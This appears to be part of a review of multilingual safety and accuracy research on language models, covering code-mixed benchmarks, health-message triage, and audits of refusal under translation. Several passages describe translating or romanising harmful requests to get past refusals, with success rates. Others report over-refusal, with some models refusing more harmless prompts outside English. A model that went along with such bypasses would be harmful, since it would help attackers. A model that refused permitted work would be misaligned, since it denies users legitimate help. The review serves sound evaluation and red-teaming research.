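In other experiments, the amount of English does matter, and mixing can raise accuracy when it adds English. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced nouns in three standard tests and compared the results with the unmixed originals. When Arabic, German, French or Chinese nouns were put into English text, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 70% to 66% or 67%. When English nouns were put into Arabic text, its accuracy rose from 61% to 66%, and that of Mistral 7B, which was weak in Arabic,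 rose from 35% to 48%.

CodeMixQA compares mixed questions only with English ones, so it can't show whether they are harder than questions written entirely in the other language. Mazumder and Anil describe an experiment that made this comparison with knowledge questions. Accuracy in Indian languages was up to about 50 percentage points lower than in English, but accuracy on code-mixed versions was only about five points lower. Adding English words to a Hindi question may therefore make it easier for the model.

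Native speakers preferred the opposite kind of mixing. They rated the questions with English grammar 2.99 out of 5 for naturalness, the lowest of the four versions, and those with the other language's grammar 3.88, the highest. They objected to phrases such as "In which año did", which puts the Spanish word for "year" in an English question. Most languages had only one or two raters, but a benchmark full of such phrases could still overestimate how well models read what bilingual people write.

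### Indi-RomCoM: seven tasks in romanised, mixed text

Das and colleagues took 100 examples from each of seven tasks, including maths problems, word analogies, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. They produced versions of each example in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, each mixed with English and written in Latin letters, at three levels of mixing that they call 25%, 50% and 75%. The next table shows seven of the 19 models. Its last column gives the share of replies that were mainly in English, even though the prompt asked for the same language and script as the input.

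| Model | English | 25% | 50% | 75% | Replies mainly in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 35.9% |
| Sarvam 30B | 64.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 54.1 | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 97.5% |
| Airavata 7B | 38.6 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 32.9 | 16.5% |
| Mistral 3B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 19.7 | 86.3% |
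| Qwen3 14B | 29.5 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 92.0% |

Sixteen of the 19 models scored lower on mixed text than on English at every level of mixing. For most models, most of the decline occurred between English and the 25% level, although Das and colleagues describe it as severe and steadily worse with density. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lost 5.3 points between English and the 25% level, then only 2.2 more by the 75% level.

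The levels are also closer together than their names suggest. Das and colleagues found that the average share of English words replaced was 25%, 29% and 36%. Even at the highest level, the share was only 9% for sentiment analysis and 15% for maths problems, where numbers and names stayed the same. Three models, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, have identical figures throughout, almost certainly because of a copying error, so there are at most 17 independent sets of results.

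Indi-RomCoM and CodeMixQA vary different things, so the finding that more mixing hurts does not necessarily contradict CodeMixQA. In Indi-RomCoM, a higher mixing level always means that Indian-language words have replaced more of the English. Scores therefore fall as English disappears, which fits what Mohamed and colleagues found. Indi-RomCoM also has no version in unmixed Hindi or Tamil, so the losses combine the effects of mixing, romanisation, translation errors and using less English.

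Replying in English and answering wrongly are separate problems. Llama 3.1 70B replied mainly in English almost every time but lost only four points, while Airavata, a model built for Hindi, usually kept to the mixed style and got two-thirds of its answers wrong. Someone who writes in mixed Hindi and English can often read an English reply, though not always a detailed one. The English-reply rates near 100% may be too high. For models they trained themselves, Das and colleagues counted a reply as English if it was mostly in plain Latin letters, which would include romanised Hindi. They say they used a language detector for the rest, but romanised Hindi is also hard to distinguish from English automatically.

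Giving models three worked examples raised scores by about six or seven points in both English and mixed text. Claude Opus 4.6's loss at the 75% level fell only from 7.5 points to 7.0. The examples apparently helped models with the task and expected format more than with the language.

Most models scored below 50% on toxicity, and Das and colleagues infer that models trained on English safety data struggle to detect harm in mixed text. But they say in their appendix that they left the toxic prompts unmixed to preserve the meaning, and mixed only the text around them. The low scores therefore don't show what happens when the harmful request itself is code-mixed. Finding that out requires a separate test of refusal.

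### Health messages in Latin letters

Khullar and colleagues had models label messages to the maternal health charity as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. They compared the models' labels with those of human annotators, who agreed with each other on 87.5% of a sample. They scored the models by weighted F1, which combines how many cases of each label a model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label.

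All eight models did worst on romanised messages. GPT-4o scored 78.5 in native scripts and 75.9 in Latin letters, while Qwen3 80B's score fell from 78.2 to 70.5. The drop varied greatly by language and reached 24 points for one model in Nepali.

These are real messages, misspellings included, but different people sent the romanised and native-script ones, and those who type in Latin letters may also ask vaguer questions. To control for this, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 health questions into all six languages in both scripts. Five models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions, so differences in what people ask can't fully explain the gap.

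CodeMixQA found no consistent penalty for Latin letters in its four Indian languages. GPT-4.1 scored 37.4 for Hindi in either script, while GPT-OSS 20B fell from 19.2 to 11.7 in Marathi and Gemma 3 27B rose from 10.2 to 11.9. The regular spelling that machines produce can't fully explain this, since Khullar and colleagues' translated questions were also machine-generated. A likelier reason is that CodeMixQA's questions contain English words and famous names, which may be enough to identify the fact being asked about. A symptom described entirely in romanised Kannada comes with fewer such clues.

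### Understanding a message but choosing the wrong label

GPT-4o's response to the message about the eighth month shows that a model can understand a message and still make the wrong decision about it. It correctly explained that the message was a general question about what to do or avoid at eight months, which should have made it a non-emergency. GPT-4o gave that label to a similar question in Marathi script, but it called the romanised message too vague to classify.

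To find out how common this is, Khullar and colleagues had Qwen3 32B write out its reasoning on the translated health questions. GPT-5.1 judged whether the reasoning captured the meaning, regardless of the final label. They kept only questions where the reasoning was judged to capture the meaning in both scripts. On these, Qwen3 scored 74.8 in native scripts, about the same as in English, but 70.9 in Latin letters.

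The average combines very different results across languages. The loss was 11.2 points in Kannada, 8.9 in Marathi and 4.7 in Nepali, but only 2.0 in Hindi and 1.0 in Telugu, and Punjabi improved slightly. GPT-5.1 also accepted reasoning that missed or slightly distorted secondary details. In triage, a detail such as how long a fever has lasted can change the right answer, so some of the apparent failures to act may have been partial misunderstandings.

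Another experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on a judge. When GPT-4o rewrote the romanised WhatsApp messages in their native scripts and then labelled the rewritten versions, its score rose from 75.9 to 80.1. It must have been able to decipher many messages that it had mislabelled in romanised form. The rewriting may also have corrected spelling and grammar, so the change of script may not account for the whole gain.

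When Qwen3 32B mislabelled romanised text, misunderstanding was more often to blame for real messages than for machine-translated questions. In Punjabi, it had misunderstood 53% of the mislabelled messages but 18% of the mislabelled questions. The figures were 27% and 8% for Hindi, and 81% and 70% for Kannada. The two sets differ in topic as well as style, but the pattern suggests that testing on translated questions understates how often comprehension fails in practice.

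### What a wrong label costs

The next table gives the average results of the four best models on the WhatsApp messages.

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Too vague | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Emergency | Not an emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Not an emergency | Not an emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Not an emergency | Too vague | 12.8% | 25.2% |
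| Not an emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |

The most dangerous mistake is to dismiss an emergency as routine, and the models made it less often with romanised messages. But they labelled a larger share of emergencies too vague. If the service responds with a follow-up question, a woman who is bleeding loses time, and she may not reply. If it puts vague messages at the back of a queue, the result could be as bad as a dismissal. False alarms almost doubled, which would take up nurses' time and could send healthy women to hospital.

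Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at the charity. They multiplied the 41 million people it has reached by the 56% of messages in Latin letters and an average performance loss of 8.6%. The estimate is rough because it treats a loss in F1 as a rate of wrong labels and assumes one message per person. The study used past messages, and no model made decisions about patients.

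Rewriting every message in its native script does not reliably help. When GPT-4o did this and reasoned step by step before labelling, the share of romanised emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. The share rose to 69.3% when GPT-4o labelled each message directly and then reread only those it had called too vague, about a quarter of messages, using the rewriting step.

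## Audits: refusal of the same requests in translation

None of these benchmarks shows whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English will also refuse it in Hindi or Amharic. To find out, auditors take a fixed set of harmful requests, translate them into several languages, send every version to several models and have a judge label the answers. The judge is sometimes a person but more often another language model. If U(L) is the unsafe response rate in language *L*, the result for that language is a gap,

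G(L) = U(L) − U(English).

A positive gap means that the model gives harmful answers more often in translation.

An audit of refusals has two sources of error that a parallel benchmark of maths problems mostly avoids. The first is grading, because software can check a maths answer against a key, but a judge has to read the answer to a harmful request and decide whether it would help anyone do harm. The second is translation, because a harmful request may become harmless when mistranslated, and answering it is then not a failure.

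### MultiJail in 2023 and 2026

In one of the first audits, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed in 2023 that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

In the same year, Deng, Zhang and colleagues released MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. Four are high-resource (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three are medium-resource (Arabic, Korean and Thai), and three are low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones.

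Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 13 models in an appendix to *ROK-FORTRESS*, their benchmark of Korean and English requests. They collected 81,900 answers, 630 for each model in each language. The unsafe response rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a ratio of 1.1, down from about 3. The next table gives each model's rate in low-resource languages minus its rate in high-resource ones.

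| Model | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

The three models with the largest gaps account for all of the average gap, and the other ten have a mean gap of −0.2 points. Two of the three are small, and one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, came out in 2024, although Lee and colleagues date all 13 models to 2025 or 2026. But the third, Mistral Large 3, is recent and has 675 billion parameters, so large gaps aren't confined to small or old models.

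Lee and colleagues write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has a gap within one point of zero, but they list a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. That is small next to the gaps from 2023 but larger than the overall gap of 2.3 points.

Lee and colleagues' significance tests are also hard to follow. They report that the overall difference isn't significant (p = 0.24), even though the two groups of languages contain more than 57,000 answers. If those answers were independent, a difference of 2.3 points would be over six standard errors. The answers aren't independent, because every model received the same requests, but the test must have used far fewer data points than the total suggests. They also mark Qwen 3's gap of −1.5 points as significant and leave Llama 3.1 8B's gap of 17.4 points unmarked, which is probably a mistake.

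A model can have a gap near zero and still be unsafe, because a model that answers a harmful request in every language has no gap. Averaged over the 13 models, more than a fifth of answers in high-resource languages were unsafe.

Newer models from the leading companies also show little or no loss. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave 14 models a safety score from 0 to 1 on 670 English prompts and on a set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. Of the other 12, seven scored lower on the four-language set, two scored the same and three scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53.

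These differences probably understate the effect of language, because the larger set presumably includes the English prompts (2,680 is four times 670). In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.49 in the other three languages, a loss of 0.16 rather than 0.12. The two models with perfect scores might still show a gap on harder prompts, since these were too easy to make either fail.

### Translated, romanised and code-mixed requests

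Benchmarks of code-mixed text did not settle whether models refuse harmful requests written that way. Ifebi and colleagues tested this with 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. They sorted the languages into four tiers, with English and Chinese in the top tier, Hindi and Swahili in the third, and Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in the lowest. They made four versions of each request: a full translation from Google Translate, a romanised version, a version that mixed English with the other language, and a version reworded by extra rounds of machine translation.

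Ifebi and colleagues gave all of these requests to three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. A judge model then labelled the answers, which were first translated back into English where necessary. They counted every answer not labelled a refusal as a successful attack, so their success rates can be much higher than the rate of unsafe responses.

With full translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of requests in the top tier and nearly 80% in the lowest, where Qwen failed to refuse about 55% and Aya about 35%. Llama's refusals dropped abruptly between the second tier, where it mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and version, and the third, where it mostly refused in only 31%.

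The form of the request mattered as much as the language:

| Language and model | Fully translated | Romanised | Code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama | 15% | 99% | – |
| Korean, Aya | 14% | 98% | – |
| Yoruba, Llama | 100% | – | 82% |
| Zulu, Llama | 97% | – | 85% |
| Scottish Gaelic, Qwen | 90% | 0% | – |
| Yoruba, Qwen | 75% | 0% | – |

The models refused most Hindi and Korean requests written in the usual script, but almost none written in Latin letters. They may have failed to refuse some of these because they misunderstood them. Khullar and colleagues found that larger models lost little accuracy on romanised Hindi, but a model with eight billion parameters may lose more. Llama refused Yoruba and Zulu requests slightly more often when they were mixed with English than when they were fully translated. The English words may have helped it recognise the topic, as they help models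 answer mixed-language questions.

The last two rows are hard to believe, because Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba already use Latin letters and romanising them should change little apart from accents and dots. An error in producing or grading the romanised versions is a likelier explanation for the fall from 90% to 0% than the one given by Ifebi and colleagues, who interpret it as evidence that a model's weakness depends on the script.

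Other figures in the paper also conflict. Qwen scored 48 points lower in romanised Russian than in the English baseline, so that baseline must have been at least 48%. Yet Qwen mostly refused in 80% of the top tier's combinations. Ifebi and colleagues class Aya as complying in 95% of the lowest tier's combinations, even though its average in that tier was about 35% with full translation and 0% in romanised Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic. The results for romanised text in particular need to be replicated.

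### One model in five audits

At least five recent audits, including the MultiJail replication and Minionese, tested Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing them on this one model can show how much the results depend on the method.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested refusal in English and 11 other languages, using several sets of prompts, including XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used 75 harmful requests in six languages, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared English with Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

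| Audit | English or top tier | Other languages | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail replication | – | 17.4 points higher in low-resource than in high-resource languages | An unsafe answer |
| Ifebi and colleagues | about 8% | Yoruba 100%, Zulu 97% | Any answer except a refusal |
| *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* | 2.5% | Turkish 30.5%, Bengali 19.4% | Any answer except a refusal |
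| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | 0% | Tagalog 6.7%, Swahili and Bengali 10.7% | An unsafe answer |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | – | Yoruba 23 points lower than English | A harmful answer |

Ifebi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B never refused in Yoruba, while researchers who tested African languages found it considerably safer in Yoruba than in English. The two results are compatible because Ifebi and colleagues counted anything other than a refusal as a failure, and the other researchers counted only harmful answers. If the model misreads a Yoruba request and writes something irrelevant, it fails only the first test. Ifebi and colleagues discarded incoherent answers, but they checked only each answer's language, length and characters, so they could have missed fluent nonsense.

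The study of Yoruba and Pidgin measured comprehension separately. Aya 101 had the largest apparent gain in safety, 35 points, but scored only 0.28 for comprehension of Yoruba. The researchers attribute this gain, and Llama's, to misunderstanding. Of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed least between languages. Its rate of harmful answers was seven points lower in Yoruba and one point lower in Pidgin.

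The English baseline also differs between the audits. Llama's unsafe response rate fell by 23 points in the first audit, so it must have answered at least 23% of those requests harmfully in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, it answered none of the 75 English requests harmfully, so the rate could only stay the same or rise in translation. The first set of requests was evidently much better at getting past the model's refusals in English.

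The baseline of 0 out of 75 is also uncertain, because a model with a true unsafe-answer rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in ten. The five other languages had between five and eight unsafe answers each, 35 out of 375 in total. That total is convincing evidence of a gap from the baseline, but the differences among the five languages are too small to rank them.

The paper acknowledges that its audit can't separate the effects of translation errors, mistakes by the judge, lack of training text and cultural framing. It also suggests that the fall from the 79% that Yong and colleagues measured to about 9% is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That comparison is weak because the 79% was for GPT-4 in late 2023, and Llama 3.1 8B is a different company's model from the following year.

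A language's resource tier does not fully predict how often a model refuses unsafe requests. Llama refused 80.6% of unsafe XSTest prompts in Bengali but 69.5% in Turkish, although there is much more Turkish text online. A developer may have included one language in its safety data and not the other.

### Translated and localised requests

A literal translation can leave a request full of American names, laws and institutions. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) therefore compared English requests with plain translations and with localised versions, whose details are adapted to a country where people speak the language. On one set of requests, translation raised the unsafe response rate of Olmo, an open model, from 0% to 13.7%. Two versions of Apertus, another open model, also became less safe in nearly every language, while a Llama model was least safe in English.

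Localising the requests had no consistent effect either. It made Apertus 8B less safe in all eight languages shown, but made three other models safer in most of them. An audit that uses only literal translations may therefore overestimate the risk to users of some models and underestimate it for users of others.

Lee and colleagues found that translation can make answers less harmful instead of more, depending on how the original request is worded. Most of their requests included elaborate tactics for getting past refusals, which experts had refined in English against American models. When professional translators put the requests into Korean, the answers scored about 10 points lower for harm, on average, than answers to the English originals. This may be partly because tactics refined in English lose their effect in translation.

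To test this, Lee and colleagues reduced every request to one or two plain sentences. The average difference in compliance between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 points, but its direction varied by model. Five open models complied 6.0 points more often in Korean, while five closed models complied 4.5 points more often in English. Two Korean models also complied more often in English, by 15.0 and 7.1 points. An audit of only the open models would therefore have confirmed the 2023 findings, which the closed models' results contradict.

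### Refusing harmless requests too

A model can keep its unsafe response rate down in translation by refusing more prompts overall. On XSTest, for example, Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but its refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the 11 other languages.

In the same experiment, with the same prompts and judge, Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer requests when they were translated, so two models of similar size can evidently fail in opposite ways.

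Lee and colleagues also paired every harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. Some models refused up to about twice as many of the harmless requests in Korean as in English, so part of the apparent safety in Korean was general caution. Caution can't explain all of it, though, because 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful answers in Korean when the comparison included only harmful requests that the models had answered. Those answers may have been less detailed or less accurate, which would make them less useful to an attacker.

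### Requests that a model handled safely in English

Instead of comparing rates over all requests, an auditor can look only at those that a model handled safely in English, and ask what share of them lead to unsafe answers in translation. This is a conditional rate,

P(unsafe in *L* | safe in English).

The auditor sets aside requests that a model already answers harmfully in English, because translation can't remove a refusal that was never there. The result isn't comparable with an ordinary gap in unsafe response rates, since the remaining requests have a rate of 0% in English by construction and translation can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The calculation excludes requests that the model answers harmfully in English but refuses in Swahili.

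Chance alone can produce a high conditional rate. Suppose a model has a 20% probability of answering any request harmfully, whatever the language. It handles about 80 of 100 requests safely in English. It answers about 16 of those 80 harmfully in translation, so the conditional rate is 20% even though language has no effect and the ordinary gap is zero. Repeating the English requests would show how much of the rate comes from this variation.

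Poor translation can raise the rate in the same way. The condition ensures that the model responded safely to the English original, but not that the translation has the same meaning. If a translator loses the word that made a request dangerous, the model may answer a harmless question. A judge who compares that answer with the English original, or notices only the sensitive topic, may label it unsafe. A translation too garbled for the model to answer lowers the rate instead. Both kinds of error are most likely in the languages with the least text, where real failures to refuse are also most likely.

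Counting only the requests that a model handles safely in English also makes rankings of models unstable, since each model is scored on a different set. In an audit of 100 requests, 20 of them borderline, model A might handle all 100 safely in English while model B answers the 20 borderline ones harmfully. If both models then answer the same 30 requests harmfully in translation, the 20 borderline ones and 10 others, model A's failure rate is 30 out of 100 (30%) and model B's is 10 out of 80 (12.5%).

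| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Handled safely in English | 100 | 80 |
| Of these, answered harmfully in translation | 30 | 10 |
| Conditional rate | 30% | 12.5% |
| Harmful answers to all 100 in translation | 30 | 30 |

By the conditional rate, model B looks more than twice as safe as model A, although the two behave identically in translation and B is worse in English. A stricter judge of the English answers would remove different requests for each model and could change their ranking again. The conditional rate can show that safe behaviour in English often fails to carry over to translated requests, but it's a poor way to choose between models.

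### Human judges in ten languages

Most audits use a model as judge, and few check how well it handles each language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. A third model judged the answers, and then people who knew the language judged them again.

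The institutes reported acceptability, the share of answers that were both safe and relevant. By the human labels, it averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the report doesn't specify which model had which score. Every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English, and the languages that lagged included Mandarin Chinese and Japanese as well as Swahili. Irrelevant answers also count as unacceptable, so these figures don't directly give the rate of unsafe responses.

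The type of request mattered at least as much as the language. Prompts that tried to override a model's instructions were the hardest to handle safely, and at least one model scored only about 50% for acceptability on them in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy prompts, one model scored 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other scored 14 points lower. An audit made up mostly of privacy questions might therefore have found no loss outside English.

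Vij and colleagues found that the judge model and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was between 6.7% and 8.9% in Korean, French and Farsi, and 5% or less in the other four languages. Japanese had the highest rate despite being a high-resource language, so a judge's errors don't depend only on how much text a language has online. Several of these disagreement rates are about as large as the gaps between languages that audits are meant to measure.

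The most common disagreement involved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge model often accepted because of the warning. The annotators' notes on Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili suggest that models may give such answers more often in translation. If so, an automatic judge will understate the gap. Automatic judging can also produce the opposite error. Models often avoided a blunt refusal in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and software that looks for an explicit "no" could mistake a polite refusal for an answer.

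Some answers were neither refusals nor harmful. When asked in Telugu about a private individual's parentage, one model produced disjointed sentences about a film career, then switched to English to discuss an unrelated actress. The institutes added a separate label for cases like this. Without it, annotators would have to label the answer acceptable or unacceptable, and either would be misleading.

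Translation also changed which prompts were harmful. The Canadian team evaluated Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt meant to test copyright violations involved a T. S. Eliot poem that is out of copyright in Canada, so a model that helped with it would have done nothing wrong. Small differences between languages aren't reliable, because there were few annotators, they sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again, and they judged only one run in each language.

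Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in judges when they compared 14 models' labels with those of human experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 on answers to the English requests but 0.65 on answers to the Korean translations. Thirteen of the 14 judges scored lower in Korean. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge overall, but in its standard mode it labelled only 77.4% of the material and refused to judge the rest.

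Auditors can avoid asking a judge to read a difficult language, but doing so introduces another source of error. Ifebi and colleagues translated answers back into English, which can make a garbled answer clear or a clear one garbled. In the XSTest audit, the judge compared each answer with the original English prompt. This helps when the translated prompt is hard to follow, but it can penalise a model for correctly answering a mistranslated prompt.

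### What developers report

Companies may place a separate filter around a model, which further complicates audits of commercial products because the filter can block a harmful request that the model would have answered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says it's unclear whether safety losses outside English come from models, filters or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, since retraining the model won't fix a filter that doesn't work in Swahili.

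Developers publish safety results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 warns that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. Its summary also says that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. That overall comparison doesn't show whether the increase was the same in every language.

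OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for the model without its surrounding safeguards, as the Forum recommends. It divides its main results on disallowed content by type, such as sexual content or gore, not by language. These tests use difficult examples from real conversations, so they may include many languages, but a reader can't tell how the model did in any one.

OpenAI also estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its content rules in ordinary use. The company took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model regenerate the final replies, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. This method forecasts total harmful output well, but it weights each language by its share of the conversations. If the rate were 8.6 in every language and then rose tenfold in one that accounts for 0.1%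 of replies, the overall rate would increase only to about 8.7.

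## A statistical model that separates language, model and request

If a model gives unsafe responses to 15% of harmful requests in Swahili, that rate depends on how safe the model is in general, how hard the requests are to handle safely, and how much switching to Swahili weakens its refusals. A few mistranslated requests can also change it. Subtracting the English rate doesn't show whether the gap comes from Swahili as a whole or from a handful of requests.

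### Item response theory

Schools have a similar problem when two students take different exams, because 60% on a hard paper may show more ability than 75% on an easy one. Item response theory, which the American graduate admissions tests GRE and GMAT use, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

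Here θ is the student's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a student one unit above it has a 73% chance. Nobody observes θ or *b* directly, so software estimates them by finding the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.

In May 2026, four researchers applied this method to refusal in ten languages. They treated models as students, harmful requests as questions and safe responses as correct answers. Their equation adds terms for language:

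P(safe) = σ(α · (θ + δ − β − γ − τ)).

| Symbol | Meaning | One value for each |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is | Model |
| δ | How much safer (or less safe, if negative) the model is in this language | Model and language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely | Request |
| γ | How much harder this language makes requests in general | Language |
| τ | How much harder this language makes this particular request | Request and language |
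| α | Discrimination, or how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

For example, a model might have a θ of 0.92 and no adjustment for the language (δ = 0). The request is easy to handle safely (β = −2), the language adds 0.2 to the difficulty, and α is 1. With no request-specific gap, the sum is 0.92 + 2 − 0.2 = 2.72, and the probability of a safe response is about 0.94. If this request has a gap τ of 1.5 in this language, the sum falls to 1.22 and the probability to about 0.77. Unsafe responses rise from about 6% to 23%, although the model and the language are the same.

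A gap of 1.5 can lower the probability by less than 17 percentage points. With an α of 2.7, about the average in the fitted model, the probability would fall only from 99.9% to 96.4%. The drop is largest for requests to which the model is about equally likely to respond safely or unsafely.

### Telling a hard language from a hard request

The researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero in English, so θ is strictly a model's safety in English, although they describe it as independent of language. When they refitted the equation with each of the other nine languages as the reference, the rankings of models by θ had an average correlation of 0.88. The choice of reference therefore changes the rankings somewhat but does not overturn them.

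The answers alone also can't determine all the unknowns in the equation. Adding 0.5 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from τ for every Swahili request leaves every predicted probability unchanged. To separate γ from τ, the researchers chose 40 requests that seemed to change least between languages, which exam designers would call anchors, and held τ near zero for them. For the remaining requests, they assumed in advance that most gaps are small and a few are large.

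This procedure was tested on simulated data in which the requests with gaps were known. When gaps were equally common in both directions, at most 4% of the chosen anchors had a gap. When half of the requests had gaps and translation made all of those harder, 60% of the chosen anchors had a gap, which is worse than choosing at random. In a mixture modelled on the real results, the figure was between 2.5% and 27%, depending on how many requests had gaps. The method could therefore mistake part of a request-specific effect for a general effect of the language.

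### 1.9 million answers

The researchers used the 315 requests in MultiJail, in all ten of its languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them small or fast versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran most of the models at four sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is, making 61 configurations of model and setting. They gave each configuration every request ten times in every language and collected 1.9 million answers in total.

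GPT-5.2 graded the answers. On a sample of 300, two human evaluators agreed with its safe or unsafe labels well beyond chance, with average kappas of 0.82 and 0.93. Agreement was lower in Chinese, Bengali and Javanese than in English, but these differences are uncertain because the sample had only 30 answers per language.

### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of Grok, xAI's family of models. The next table shows Grok's results in English and in MultiJail's three low-resource languages, with 50,400 answers per language.

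| Language | Unsafe | Failed to understand | Unsafe, after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Most of the difference comes from the versions of Grok that answer without reasoning first. Their unsafe response rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The gap was much smaller for the versions that reason, which had rates of 10.0% in English and 6.8% in Bengali.

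To check whether misunderstanding explained the lower rates, the researchers had another model look for answers that showed a failure to understand the language, such as a request for a translation or an off-topic reply. It found them in 2.2% of Grok's answers in the three low-resource languages. Excluding these answers and the few that a filter blocked barely changes the rates, as the last column of the table shows.

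An answer passed this lenient check if it engaged with the topic at all, even if the model had misread an important word. But to bring the unsafe response rate up to the English level, nearly a third of the Javanese answers would have to be misunderstandings, and the check would have to have missed most of them.

This makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for the reversal, but blanket refusal remains possible. The test included no matched harmless requests, so Grok may refuse more requests of every kind in Bengali. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, for example, Qwen2.5 7B refused more safe prompts in other languages than in English. Some MultiJail requests also hardly call for refusal, such as one about how to stop criminals from misusing one's own credit card. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or open to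 a harmless reading.

### Is the reversal due to English wording?

The reversal also appeared on XSafety, a second set of harmful requests translated with Google Translate, so MultiJail's particular translations are unlikely to be responsible. But both sets were originally written in English, and a request may be most persuasive in the language it was written in, as the Korean results of Lee and colleagues suggest.

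The researchers consider this explanation unlikely, because every model received the same requests, yet the reversal appears mostly in one company's models. That doesn't rule it out, since one company's models could be more susceptible to persuasive English than another's. A better test would use requests that native speakers wrote in each language, matched for meaning and severity.

Other studies provide little evidence on Grok. Lee and colleagues didn't include it when they repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models. *AIR-BENCH Live* tested a newer version, Grok 4.3, which scored 0.72 for safety both on English prompts and on a set that also included Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Two DeepSeek models scored 0.03 higher on the larger set. The reversal may therefore be specific to older Grok models, to less common languages or to MultiJail's style of request.

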